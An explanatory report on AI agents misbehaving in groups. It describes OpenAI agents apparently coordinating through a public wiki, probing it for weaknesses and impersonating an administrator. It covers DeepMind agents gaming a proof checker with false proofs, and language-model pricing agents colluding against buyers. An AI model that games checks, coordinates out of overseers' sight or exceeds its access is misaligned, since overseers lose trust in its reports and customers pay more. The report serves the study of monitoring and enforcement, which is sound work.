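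These limits matter for explaining how separate agents all found the same obscure wiki, a question Willison (2026) raises in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. He suggests that reinforcement learning may have built knowledge of the site into the model's weights, so that new agents started with it. The jump in activity on June 16, three weeks after the first successful edits, would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had started a new batch of exercises with more repeated questions.

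The agents may also have thought of similar places independently. While looking for traces of agents, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, to list early forums and wikis that agents might be able to use. The software behind DSEWiki was second under wikis. If a different company's model could suggest the same kind of site, copies of one OpenAI model would be even more likely to make similar guesses. This explains why the agents chose that kind of site better than it explains why they chose this particular wiki. OpenAI could test whether the model's weights played a part by checking whether new agents went straight to DSEWiki before they had seen any mention of it.

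### Searching for other sites

Within hours of the study's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for similar names and phrases elsewhere. It found posts on sites the study had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that agents "seemingly" built by OpenAI had acted on further sites.

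That caution is justified, because similar wording links two sets of posts but does not show who was running the agents. Publishing the data also made the wording easy to imitate, so posts that a site can date to before September 4 are more reliable evidence than later ones.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits on its own services that it believes OpenAI's agents made. Most were tests in areas that general readers do not see. Some agents also kept notes about their tasks on a public note-taking service, but the foundation found no evidence that this led to coordination, according to Business Today's *OpenAI agent sparks chaos again; Wikimedia flags millions of requests, unauthorised edits*. So agents from the same company can write in the same public place without working together. The evidence of coordination on DSEWiki is the agents' replies and shared answers, and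 it does not depend on who ran the agents.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first said that it could not respond meaningfully because Reuters, which broke the story, and the study's authors had refused to show it the report before publication. But Mint reports that, after analysing the material, OpenAI rejected a claim by Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, that some of the activity amounted to a hacking attempt. Olejnik's claim covered only part of the activity. The agents posted on a wiki that anyone can edit, which is hardly a break-in, but they also looked for weaknesses in the site and impersonated an administrator. In a later statement, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own but did not address those details.

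OpenAI also did not say in the statement when it had learned about the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied a narrower claim, that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said it had not disclosed the case because the case resembled unintended behaviour it had already reported. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, a spokesperson added that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on that attack.

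Von Arx believes that earlier disclosure would probably have prevented that attack. If OpenAI's staff found the wiki on June 21, the company had more than two weeks before it resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. But some employees had known about the message board in the package store since late May, and that had not stopped the tests. Another internal warning might have changed little, so her argument depends mainly on the pressure a public account would have created.

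The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such cases, along with six incidents it had not previously reported. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report incidents to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. This still leaves the decision to investigate with OpenAI, whose staff had judged the wiki case too similar to earlier ones to disclose.

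## False proofs in the shared library of 100 research agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers told 100 agents to collaborate on mathematics. The researchers gave the agents official communication channels, whereas OpenAI's agents had to improvise their own. A method of cheating still spread through the group in under half an hour, but this time about a quarter of the agents objected.

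All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to tbreak, a technology site, they had the same weights and core instructions, but each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona. Their task was to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes the statements as ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public bulletin board, message one another directly, read a library of accepted proofs and send complaints to the organisers. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to get around the checks would earn no credit.

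### How the false proofs spread

The run started at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw in the automatic checker, which did not fully test whether a submission proved the intended statement. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to get false proofs accepted for the other 34 problems. They averaged one false proof every 48 seconds, compared with one genuine proof every 92 seconds before, even though the remaining problems were presumably harder.

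The cheat spread mainly through the library. The platform added every accepted submission automatically, so nobody reviewed an entry before other agents could read it. Agents who went there to study successful proofs found the false ones, worked out the method and saved it in their own reference files, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Some later shared the method in direct messages.

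In the AI Village, agents trusted an empty file because of its name. The DeepMind agents had better reason to trust their shared library, since every entry had passed a check. Those that copied the method also generally understood what they were copying. The false entries had no mathematical value, but they accurately showed how to earn credit, so an agent that cared mainly about credit had no reason to correct them.

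The platform also locked each problem permanently once it had accepted a submission. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes the race that followed. A false proof earned its author credit and took the problem away from any agent still working on a real proof. The agents that cheated were also racing one another, so the run was more a cascade than collusion, although some of them shared the method.

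### What changed the converts' minds

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the 100 agents into four groups: 9 per cent exploited the flaw without hesitation, 5 per cent cheated after first holding back, 24 per cent refused and objected, and 62 per cent never noticed the flaw. The 14 agents that cheated took all 34 remaining problems. The 14 per cent in The Next Web's headline understates how tempting the cheat was, because most agents never had the chance to refuse it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 37 per cent cheated.

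tbreak reports what some of the converts wrote. Prover-mu had worried about losing credit, but after seeing other agents' false proofs pass, it concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to win "with math alone" and gave up after other agents used the cheat to claim problems ahead of it. Prover-zeta noted an "ethical dilemma", then cheated faster as the problems ran out.

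The timing fits these explanations, since the converts started cheating only after they had seen it succeed or had lost problems to it. The lock put honest agents at a disadvantage, because a genuine proof earned nothing if a false one arrived first. The organisers also never enforced their warning. If they had publicly rejected even one false proof, prover-mu would have had less reason to call the warning a bluff.

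### The agents that objected

Prover-beta and Prover-rho acted as whistleblowers, reporting wrongdoing within their own group to someone who might stop it, though nobody had told them to. Prover-beta discovered the false proofs after losing a difficult problem. It warned three other agents, filed bug reports and stopped work until the organisers restored fair conditions. Prover-rho tested the flaw privately and confirmed that it could be exploited, but declined to use it. It then posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit.

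Other agents asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several suggested better checks, though according to Clark at least two of those agents also took up cheating.

None of this stopped the cheating, because the organisers were not reading complaints during the run and agents could not remove entries, reopen problems or penalise anyone. The boycott may even have helped the cheating agents, since each agent that stopped work left them with one fewer competitor.

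The objections stand out because investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found no agent that had alerted a human. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepMind's agents had somewhere to send a complaint. They also had a motive to complain, because cheating took problems away from other agents. OpenAI's agents mostly stood to gain from one another's discoveries, and the victims were outside the group. The two groups also formed differently. DeepMind put all 100 agents on the same platform, whereas OpenAI's agents may have been looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board. The models and their training differed too, and comparing the two cases cannot show which difference mattered most.

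Some agents may have objected because they suspected a test. Prover-phi wrote that someone had planted the open problems to see whether agents would exploit them. The Next Web calls this guess correct, but also explains that the researchers had set out to study collaboration. Even a mistaken suspicion could have affected behaviour. If other objectors shared it, agents might blow the whistle less often when they believe their work is real.

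### The arithmetic of a cascade

If r agents read each false entry and a share p of them copy it, each adding one new false entry to the library, then every false entry leads to r × p new ones on average. The number of new false entries grows with each round of copying if r × p is above 1, and eventually falls to zero if it is below 1.

If ten agents read each false entry (r = 10) and each has a 20 per cent chance of copying it (p = 0.2), each entry leads to an average of r × p = 2 more. One false entry then leads to 2 more, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, for an expected total of 63 after five rounds, counting the original. If the chance of copying is only 5 per cent, r × p is 0.5 and the expected total never exceeds 2.

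The following examples start with one false entry in the library. They assume that an entry normally gets its ten readers at a steady rate over 20 minutes.

| Measure | New false entries per entry | Expected total after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 63 |
| A check that stops 60 per cent of new false entries | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | about 4 |
| Removal after 5 minutes | 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 | about 2 |
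| Removal after 15 minutes | 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 | about 21 |
| Penalties that cut copying to 8 per cent | 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 | about 4 |

To end the cascade in this example, a check has to stop just over half of the false entries that use this cheat. DeepMind's checker let the cheat through every time, so it did not slow the spread. Removal has to happen within ten minutes, and it does not erase the method from agents' own notes.

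If the organisers instead hold each submission for an hour before others can read it, r × p remains 2 and the cheat eventually spreads just as far. But five rounds of copying then take at least five hours, which helps if someone uses that time to check entries or read complaints.

These figures are averages. If ten agents read the first entry and each has a 20 per cent chance of copying it, the chance that none do is about one in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Growth slows once most of the willing agents know the method or few problems remain. The calculation does not apply to failures caused by a shared update, which can reach every agent without copying.

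The DeepMind figures put p at roughly 0.35, since 13 of the 37 agents that learned of the cheat, not counting prover-theta, used it. At that rate, the cheat keeps spreading if each agent that adopts it exposes three others. The true value of p could be lower, because some of the 62 unaware agents may have read a false proof without noticing anything odd. Even so, a cascade can grow in a group where most informed agents refuse to cheat.

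Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar threshold for errors that agents pass on in messages. They predict early growth when

β × ρ > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from one neighbour in one round, and δ is the chance that it drops the error in a round. The third quantity, ρ, measures how densely the agents are connected. It is the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, and if every agent hears from five others, it equals 5. An adopted error lasts 1/δ rounds on average, so β × ρ ÷ δ plays the same part as r × p.

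For groups whose agents talked freely with one another, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With so little correction, an error would spread even if each agent heard from only one other. But in a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth even though an error can still travel from one end to the other.

Xie and colleagues measured how far an error would spread by planting an outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. They used six common software frameworks for running groups of agents. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some groups where one agent had the job of reviewing the work. Agents have good reason to trust their instructions, so an ordinary mistake would probably spread less easily.

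In two frameworks where a supervisor passed information to workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent. DeepMind's library was in a similar position to the supervisor, because every agent could read it.

Xie and colleagues then added software that breaks messages into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict the confirmed ones and either checks or labels those that remain uncertain. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. The results support checking information before it spreads, but the DeepMind run shows that agents will trust false claims more readily if the process that confirms them is flawed.

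### Would cutting communication have worked better?

Paglieri and colleagues oppose cutting agents off from one another. As The Indian Express reports, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will build unmonitored ones. They propose channels that are attractive to agents and that people can monitor, graduated sanctions, and rules that the agents help to make.

Their proposal draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. *From Firms to Computation*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, lists her principles, which include clear limits on who may use a resource, rules that suit local conditions, and a say in those rules for the people affected. Monitors should answer to the users, penalties should fit the seriousness of the violation, and disputes should be quick and cheap to resolve.

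In the DeepMind run, false proofs polluted the shared resource, the library. The agents could all read the library, so they could monitor it. But they could not impose penalties, had no working way to settle disputes, and could not change the lock that had set off the race. According to tbreak, Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

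Institutions can only use agents' capacity to object if the agents have it. *Governance by Design* (2026), which applies Ostrom's work to societies of agents, points out that her principles do not directly cover how members acquire or preserve values. DeepMind's platform depended on 24 agents choosing to object, and none of its rules ensured that they would.

Prover-beta found the fraud by reading the library, which is the best evidence for keeping channels open. Without the library, the honest agents would have had little chance of discovering why they were losing. OpenAI's agents also rebuilt their message board after staff unknowingly erased it, which suggests that removing a channel may not stop agents from seeking one.

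But the OpenAI cases are weaker evidence against isolation than they seem. Those agents could all write to a shared software store or reach the public internet, so their isolation was incomplete. Isolation that works leaves no incident to investigate, so the known cases come from failures. If DeepMind's agents had worked separately, prover-theta could still have cheated, but other agents would have had to find the flaw themselves. They would also have lost any help the library gave them with the 37 genuine proofs.

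Press accounts of the experiment mention no comparison run without channels. The cheats took every remaining problem while the channels were open, so openness alone was not enough to stop them. Whether adding sanctions would have stopped them is unknown, because the agents never had any to use.

Sanctions may not work on agents as they do on people. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, notes that an agent without lasting memory may not know it has been punished, so the system has to enforce the penalty, for example by withdrawing the agent's right to submit. Johnson tested a review procedure on 100 simulated agents. In the harsher of two scenarios, 81 per cent of the entries the procedure accepted were good, compared with 74 per cent under simple majority voting. Most of the benefit came from sealed votes, which stopped reviewers from following one another. The procedure also included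 graduated sanctions, but the simulation never triggered them.

Letting agents write the rules may not produce effective penalties either. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on with rules that an outside program selected, in a game about contributing to a common fund. The program chose a rule under which agents paid to punish members who contributed too little. In one case, the agents instead agreed that the system would correct low contributions automatically, although nothing in the simulation could do so. Such a rule would have done little to help on DeepMind's platform, which already had a warning about enforcement that never came.

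Agents may also be reluctant to report one another if the consequences are severe. Fortune (2026) describes experiments suggesting that AI supervisors may give inaccurate reviews when a bad one could get another agent shut down. Some critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) attribute the results to the experimental set-up. If the effect is real, it is a reason to prefer mild penalties, such as losing credit for one false proof, over removing the agent.

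Stricter checking seems the most direct solution for this task. Some agents proposed comparing the final theorem with the intended one in a separate environment, which would probably have stopped this cheat. Paglieri and colleagues reply that patching checkers becomes a contest in which agents looking for flaws have the advantage. That argument is stronger for tasks such as writing a research report, where no program can determine whether the work is good. Formal mathematics is unusual because, once a computer has the right theorem statement, it can verify a proof exactly.

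The organisers could also have changed the rule that locked a problem once a proof was accepted. If credit had stayed provisional for an hour, and problems had reopened when a proof turned out to be false, an agent would have gained much less from a quick fake. This would have removed much of the pressure on the agents that switched to faking proofs, without cutting any communication channel or giving agents power over one another.

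The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But repeating the experiment does not show what caused the behaviour or how another model would act. Paglieri and colleagues would need to vary the channels, the sanctions and the lock separately to test their proposal. Kumari cautions that the experiment does not show agents can reliably govern themselves in the real world.

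Any trial of sanctions would need a rule for who may remove an entry. Anderson would ideally use monitors from a different model family. They should also have no stake in the race, since a competing agent that could delete false proofs could also delete its rivals' genuine ones.

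## Pricing software that learns from rivals and from pooled data

Rival sellers' pricing programs can influence one another without exchanging messages, because each can track the others' prices. When the programs adjust to those prices, the prices serve as a shared record. This kind of learning already affects customers. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research showing that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

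Software can raise prices in two ways without sellers communicating with one another. Separate programs can each learn from the market's response until they stop undercutting one another. Or competitors can take pricing advice from one vendor, whose system learns from their combined private data.

### How a program learns not to undercut

Much of the research on separate programs uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores. Each row stands for a situation, such as the prices two sellers charged in the last round, and each column stands for a price the program could charge next. The score in each cell, called Q, is the program's running estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less.

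Every round has four steps:

1. The program finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest Q, but sometimes it explores by trying a random price.
3. It observes its own profit and its rival's new price.
4. It updates the Q of the price it chose:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α determines how far one round's experience shifts the estimate, and δ determines how much the future counts.

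Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and the Q for keeping a high price is 100. The program keeps the price, earns 12 and reaches a situation whose best Q is 110. This round's estimate for keeping the price is 12 + 0.9 × 110 = 111, so the Q rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 111 = 101.1. Undercutting might have earned 15 at once but started a price war, a situation whose best Q is only 90, so its value would be 15 + 0.9 × 90 = 96. Over many rounds, the high price comes to have the higher Q, although the program was given no information about price wars.

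Calvano and three co-authors (2020) had Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, and later experiments have used their work as a template. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Fish and co-authors add that the punishment faded over several rounds. A short price war can be enough to make undercutting unprofitable, without the harm that an endless one would do to the punisher. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the result held when Calvano's team varied the sellers' costs, the level of demand and the number of firms.

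Calvano's team measured collusion by the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain measures sellers' profit on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. Competitive profit is what sellers earn when none of them could earn more by changing only its own price. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if a single owner set every price. If observed profit is 140, competitive profit is 100 and monopoly profit is 150, the profit gain is (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100) = 0.8, so the sellers have captured 80 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

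Profit gain can be low even when prices are high. If sellers charge far more than a monopolist would, they lose so many customers that their profits fall, even though the remaining buyers pay more. Researchers therefore need to report prices as well as profit gain.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Q-learning programs have practical weaknesses that make some economists doubt these simulations. Fish and co-authors point out that the programs need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them once they are in use. To train one, a firm would have to lose money for a long time or use a simulation that resembled its real market.

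A more fundamental objection is that the programs may have explored too little. Lee cites two studies in which this produced seemingly collusive prices. A program that rarely tries low prices may never learn that undercutting is profitable, and it will then charge a high price whatever its rival does. Buyers lose just as much, but this is not tacit collusion as defined earlier, because the sellers' reactions don't keep the price up. Insufficient exploration should also be easier to fix than tacit collusion. Lee cites another study, which found that prices can depend on whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also from what other prices would have earned.

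When a rival cuts its price, the programs cut theirs and later raise them again. This pattern of punishment and return is the best evidence that they learned to collude, because a program that had merely failed to explore would have no reason to respond this way. It shows that such programs can learn a collusive strategy, but not that the programs actually sold to firms have learned one.

In a study of German petrol stations, Assad and co-authors (2024) found that in local markets with two competing firms, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand better, a lone adopter should have benefited too. The result suggests that the programs affected competition between the stations. It does not show how, because it is impossible to tell from margins alone whether the programs punished price cuts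 or both stations followed the same vendor's advice.

### One adviser for many competitors

A shared vendor can align prices even if none of its clients reacts to a rival. Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at 1,000 euros a month. Raising the rent to 1,100 euros would drive away 15 tenants and cut the landlord's monthly income from 100,000 to 93,500 euros. A landlord who looked only at these figures would not raise the rent.

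If ten of the 15 tenants moved into empty flats owned by the vendor's other clients, who charge 1,000 euros, those clients would gain 10,000 euros, and the combined income of all the clients would rise by 3,500. A system that learned to maximise that combined income would recommend the rent increase. If it also advised the other clients to raise their rents, tenants would have fewer cheap flats to move to, and the next increase would drive away even fewer of them.

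A vendor that pools its clients' data may well try to maximise each client's income separately rather than their combined income. Even then, private data on rivals' rents and empty flats removes much of the risk in raising a price. A landlord acting alone has to guess whether competitors will follow, whereas the vendor can see what they charge and also recommends their rents. Each client can act purely in its own interest, without contacting another client, and still end up charging more than it would have under competition.

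The vendor's software is then a shared cause of higher rents. This cause is easier to find than the one in the German petrol market, because one company holds the data, the formula and a record of its recommendations.

The best-known dispute over pricing software that pools data involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. As Keppo and colleagues describe it, the US Justice Department's case against the company targeted information-sharing as a mechanism that enables coordination. Pooled data can also have innocent uses, since it may show a landlord that rents are too high to fill a building. Recommendations matter only if clients follow them. The most useful evidence would be how often clients accept the advice and whether the software recommends cuts as readily as increases.

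Keppo and colleagues tested part of the theory with pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. When both agents were patient and had the same data, they set prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The researchers argue that this happened because a seller who cannot reliably detect a price cut cannot credibly threaten to punish it.

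This gives the Justice Department's theory some indirect support. The experiment compared equal access with unequal access, whereas a ban on sharing would take the same data away from every client. The agents also learned from past prices rather than from a vendor's pool of confidential records.

Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions instead of fining them. A similar remedy for pricing software could limit what data a vendor may collect and what it may use to train its system. The training limit would be needed because the system's weights can retain patterns from confidential data after the vendor has deleted the records.

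### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid one of the main objections to Q-learning, because a firm can give them a pricing task without training them for it. Fish and co-authors tested this in Calvano's market with two agents running on GPT-4. Each agent set one firm's price for 300 rounds. It could see prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and it wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

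The researchers compared two prompts that instructed the agent to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and included a statement that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices generally settled above the competitive level. With the prompt that stressed profitability, prices were much higher and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. GPT-4 had already learned that undercutting sells more, so stating this in the other prompt did not cause the difference.

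Judging by their notes, the agents seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and co-authors restarted completed runs at an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and compared its next price with the original. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of about 5 per cent of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Prices fell by a similar amount when the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting instead, so the content of the sentences must have mattered, although deleting the old notes could have caused some of the rise.

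The agents' prices also followed their rivals' prices up and down, and did so more strongly with the profitability prompt. This fits reward and punishment, although the researchers measured it from ordinary price movements and did not force one agent to cut its price to see how its rivals would respond.

When Fish and co-authors added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Economic theory predicts that impatient sellers collude less, because they care less about a future price war. But with the added instruction, the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that telling the model to put less weight on the future made the future more prominent in its reasoning.

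Keppo and colleagues found the opposite with DeepSeek-R1. Two agents that they told to focus on short-term profit priced competitively, and a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised prices by only 10 per cent. The theory may predict one model's behaviour and fail for another, which would make it hard for a regulator to judge pricing agents by reading their instructions.

Newer models still show the tendency, though not always as strongly. In February 2026 Fish and co-authors repeated the profitability test with GPT-5.2. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, for a profit gain of about 0.43. GPT-4 had reached about 0.55 even with the undercutting prompt. Garra repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). With the profitability prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended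 above the competitive price but only about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average was below the competitive price. The prompt's wording therefore affected prices in another company's model too, but the original finding that both prompts raise prices did not replicate.

All these agents learned only through prices and their own notes. In real use, a developer might also train its next model on conversations in which rival firms asked for pricing advice. Fish and co-authors prevented this by keeping their queries out of later training, and they leave open how much such training matters. They also suggest that models might learn collusive behaviour from published research and court cases about collusion. If so, exposing the problem could make it slightly worse, although nobody has yet traced a model's pricing behaviour to particular documents.

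### Would different models compete harder?

Lee tested whether sellers compete harder when they use different models. The simulated market had four sellers, which used inexpensive models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. The agents could not communicate, and Lee kept their reasoning to a minimum. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

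| Sellers in the market | Average profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT market had the lowest profit gain but the highest price. In 14 of its 20 runs, the agents' prices drifted well above the monopoly price, and the agents lost customers. An investigator who looked only at profits might have mistaken this market for the most competitive.

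Mixing models had no consistent effect. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did in a single-model market, while the market with one agent from each company was nearly competitive. Lee reports that this last market was significantly less collusive than the single-model markets, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. The average profit gain was 0.31 across all the mixtures and 0.40 across the single-model markets, and this difference was not significant either.

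Lee's agents also sustained high prices with little punishment. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price only about one time in five. In many runs the agents seem to have settled on a price early and kept it. Four of the Gemini runs stayed at the agents' opening price of 3.00. At that price each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit, but the agents described the arrangement as stable and cooperative. Buyers paid far too much, but the sellers gained nothing, so these runs don't meet the definition of collusion used here.

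The high-priced agents rarely retaliated, so others could profit by charging less. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened at the highest price and did the most to keep prices up, but its partners charged slightly less and took many of its customers. Similarly, when Fish and co-authors paired agents using their two different prompts, the agent that charged less earned more. A penalty aimed at the firm that leads a price rise could therefore miss the firm that profits most from it.

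When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 2 to 8 per cent of the competitive level. Pairing a larger version of DeepSeek-R1 with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Three patient agents raised prices by 36 per cent, more than two agents did, but four raised them by only 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent.

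More competing sellers may therefore be a better safeguard than more model suppliers. But Lee's four Claude agents earned close to monopoly profits, so adding sellers does not guarantee competition.

### Warnings, penalties and new rivals

The DeepMind experiment left open whether enforced penalties would have worked better than a warning. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two agents each made two products, and they could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product.

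The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. With no rules against collusion, half the runs ended in what they classed as severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions reduced the share only to 44.4 per cent. When the researchers enforced public rules, it fell to 5.6 per cent.

A conventional program with no language model enforced the rules. It looked for signs such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output together. Offenders first received a warning, then fines that rose from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. They could return to good standing by competing again. Every agent saw the rules and its current status before each decision.

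This design follows a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that the program detects and penalises the collusion, and S is the loss an agent then expects. If dividing the market adds 100 to profit and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the expected loss has to be at least 400. A written ban imposes no loss, so a profit-seeking agent has no financial reason to obey it.

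The penalties did not deter every agent. Enforcers issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. About a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

How much buyers would have gained is also uncertain. The enforcement program and the final score relied on some of the same measures of market division, so agents may have learned to avoid the signs of collusion while keeping some of its benefits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. Total profits were about 16 per cent lower than in the runs without rules, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines, so it does not show how much prices improved.

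Written warnings worked slightly better in other experiments. In Garra's market, a warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, whereas in the Cournot market the same model divided the market more after receiving the ban. A warning is easy enough to add that it is worth including, but a firm could not rely on it as proof that its agent competes.

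Garra had more success with measures that changed what the agents could earn. One deducted the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging from their profits, which brought prices close to the competitive level. Unlike a fixed fine, such damages grow with the harm. Adding an active new competitor worked even better, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark. Penalties also worked on Q-learning programs in a simulation described by Idowu and colleagues, where collusion almost disappeared once a large enough penalty applied to prices above the market average.

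Each of these penalties depends on someone knowing roughly how sellers would behave if they were competing. Researchers can calculate this because they wrote the equations for demand and cost. A regulator looking at real flats or airline tickets has to estimate it, and with a poor estimate could punish sellers who raised prices only because their costs had risen.

### Does the law require an agreement?

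Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and this leaves a gap when separate programs learn to keep prices high. No seller has contacted another, and the owners may not know what their software has learned. The economist Timo Klein, quoted by Fish and co-authors, warns that such conduct "may be very difficult to prosecute". Messages between agents would give investigators something closer to ordinary evidence. In simulated vending businesses, agents used such messages to form cartels.

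Competitors that share a pricing vendor leave more evidence. Each has a contract with the vendor and may know that the others do too. This doesn't prove that the competitors agreed with one another, but it gives investigators documents to examine and people to question. In 2023 the law firm Winston & Strawn warned clients about adopting pricing software on the understanding that rivals will use it and that it will help stabilise prices. On that view, a company's reason for choosing the software may matter as much as what the software does.

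Ignorance may not be a safe defence either. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official for criminal antitrust enforcement, said that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. But a small shop that rents a language model can do little to meet this standard. When Fish and co-authors asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the researchers' own experiments.

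Dropping the requirement of an agreement would close the gap, but it could also penalise ordinary competent selling. Rules for shared vendors are easier to write, because they can limit which confidential data the software uses and whose profits it maximises. These rules would do little about separate programs that learn only from public prices.

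## Audits that measure collusion among language-model agents

Researchers can compare the prices that pricing agents set with the competitive level. A team of agents working for one owner has no competitive price, so an auditor needs another way to tell whether some members are serving themselves at the team's expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's score with the best score it could have achieved. It also uses a separate language model to rate the agents' messages for signs of collusion, in order to check whether agents that talk about colluding actually do it.

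### Measuring what the team loses

The tests are distributed constraint optimisation problems, a standard kind of planning puzzle. Each agent makes some of the decisions, choosing each from a fixed list of options. A formula computes one team score from all the choices, and every agent is supposed to maximise that score. Agents hold different private information, so they talk for several rounds before making their final choices.

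In one version, agents act for software engineers who are dividing up tickets, or small pieces of work. The team gains points for finishing tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses points when an agent takes a ticket that doesn't suit it or two agents claim the same one. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while a "provisioner" agent moves scarce supplies between hospitals. In a third, agents schedule meetings.

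The basic measure is regret:

regret = best achievable team score − score obtained

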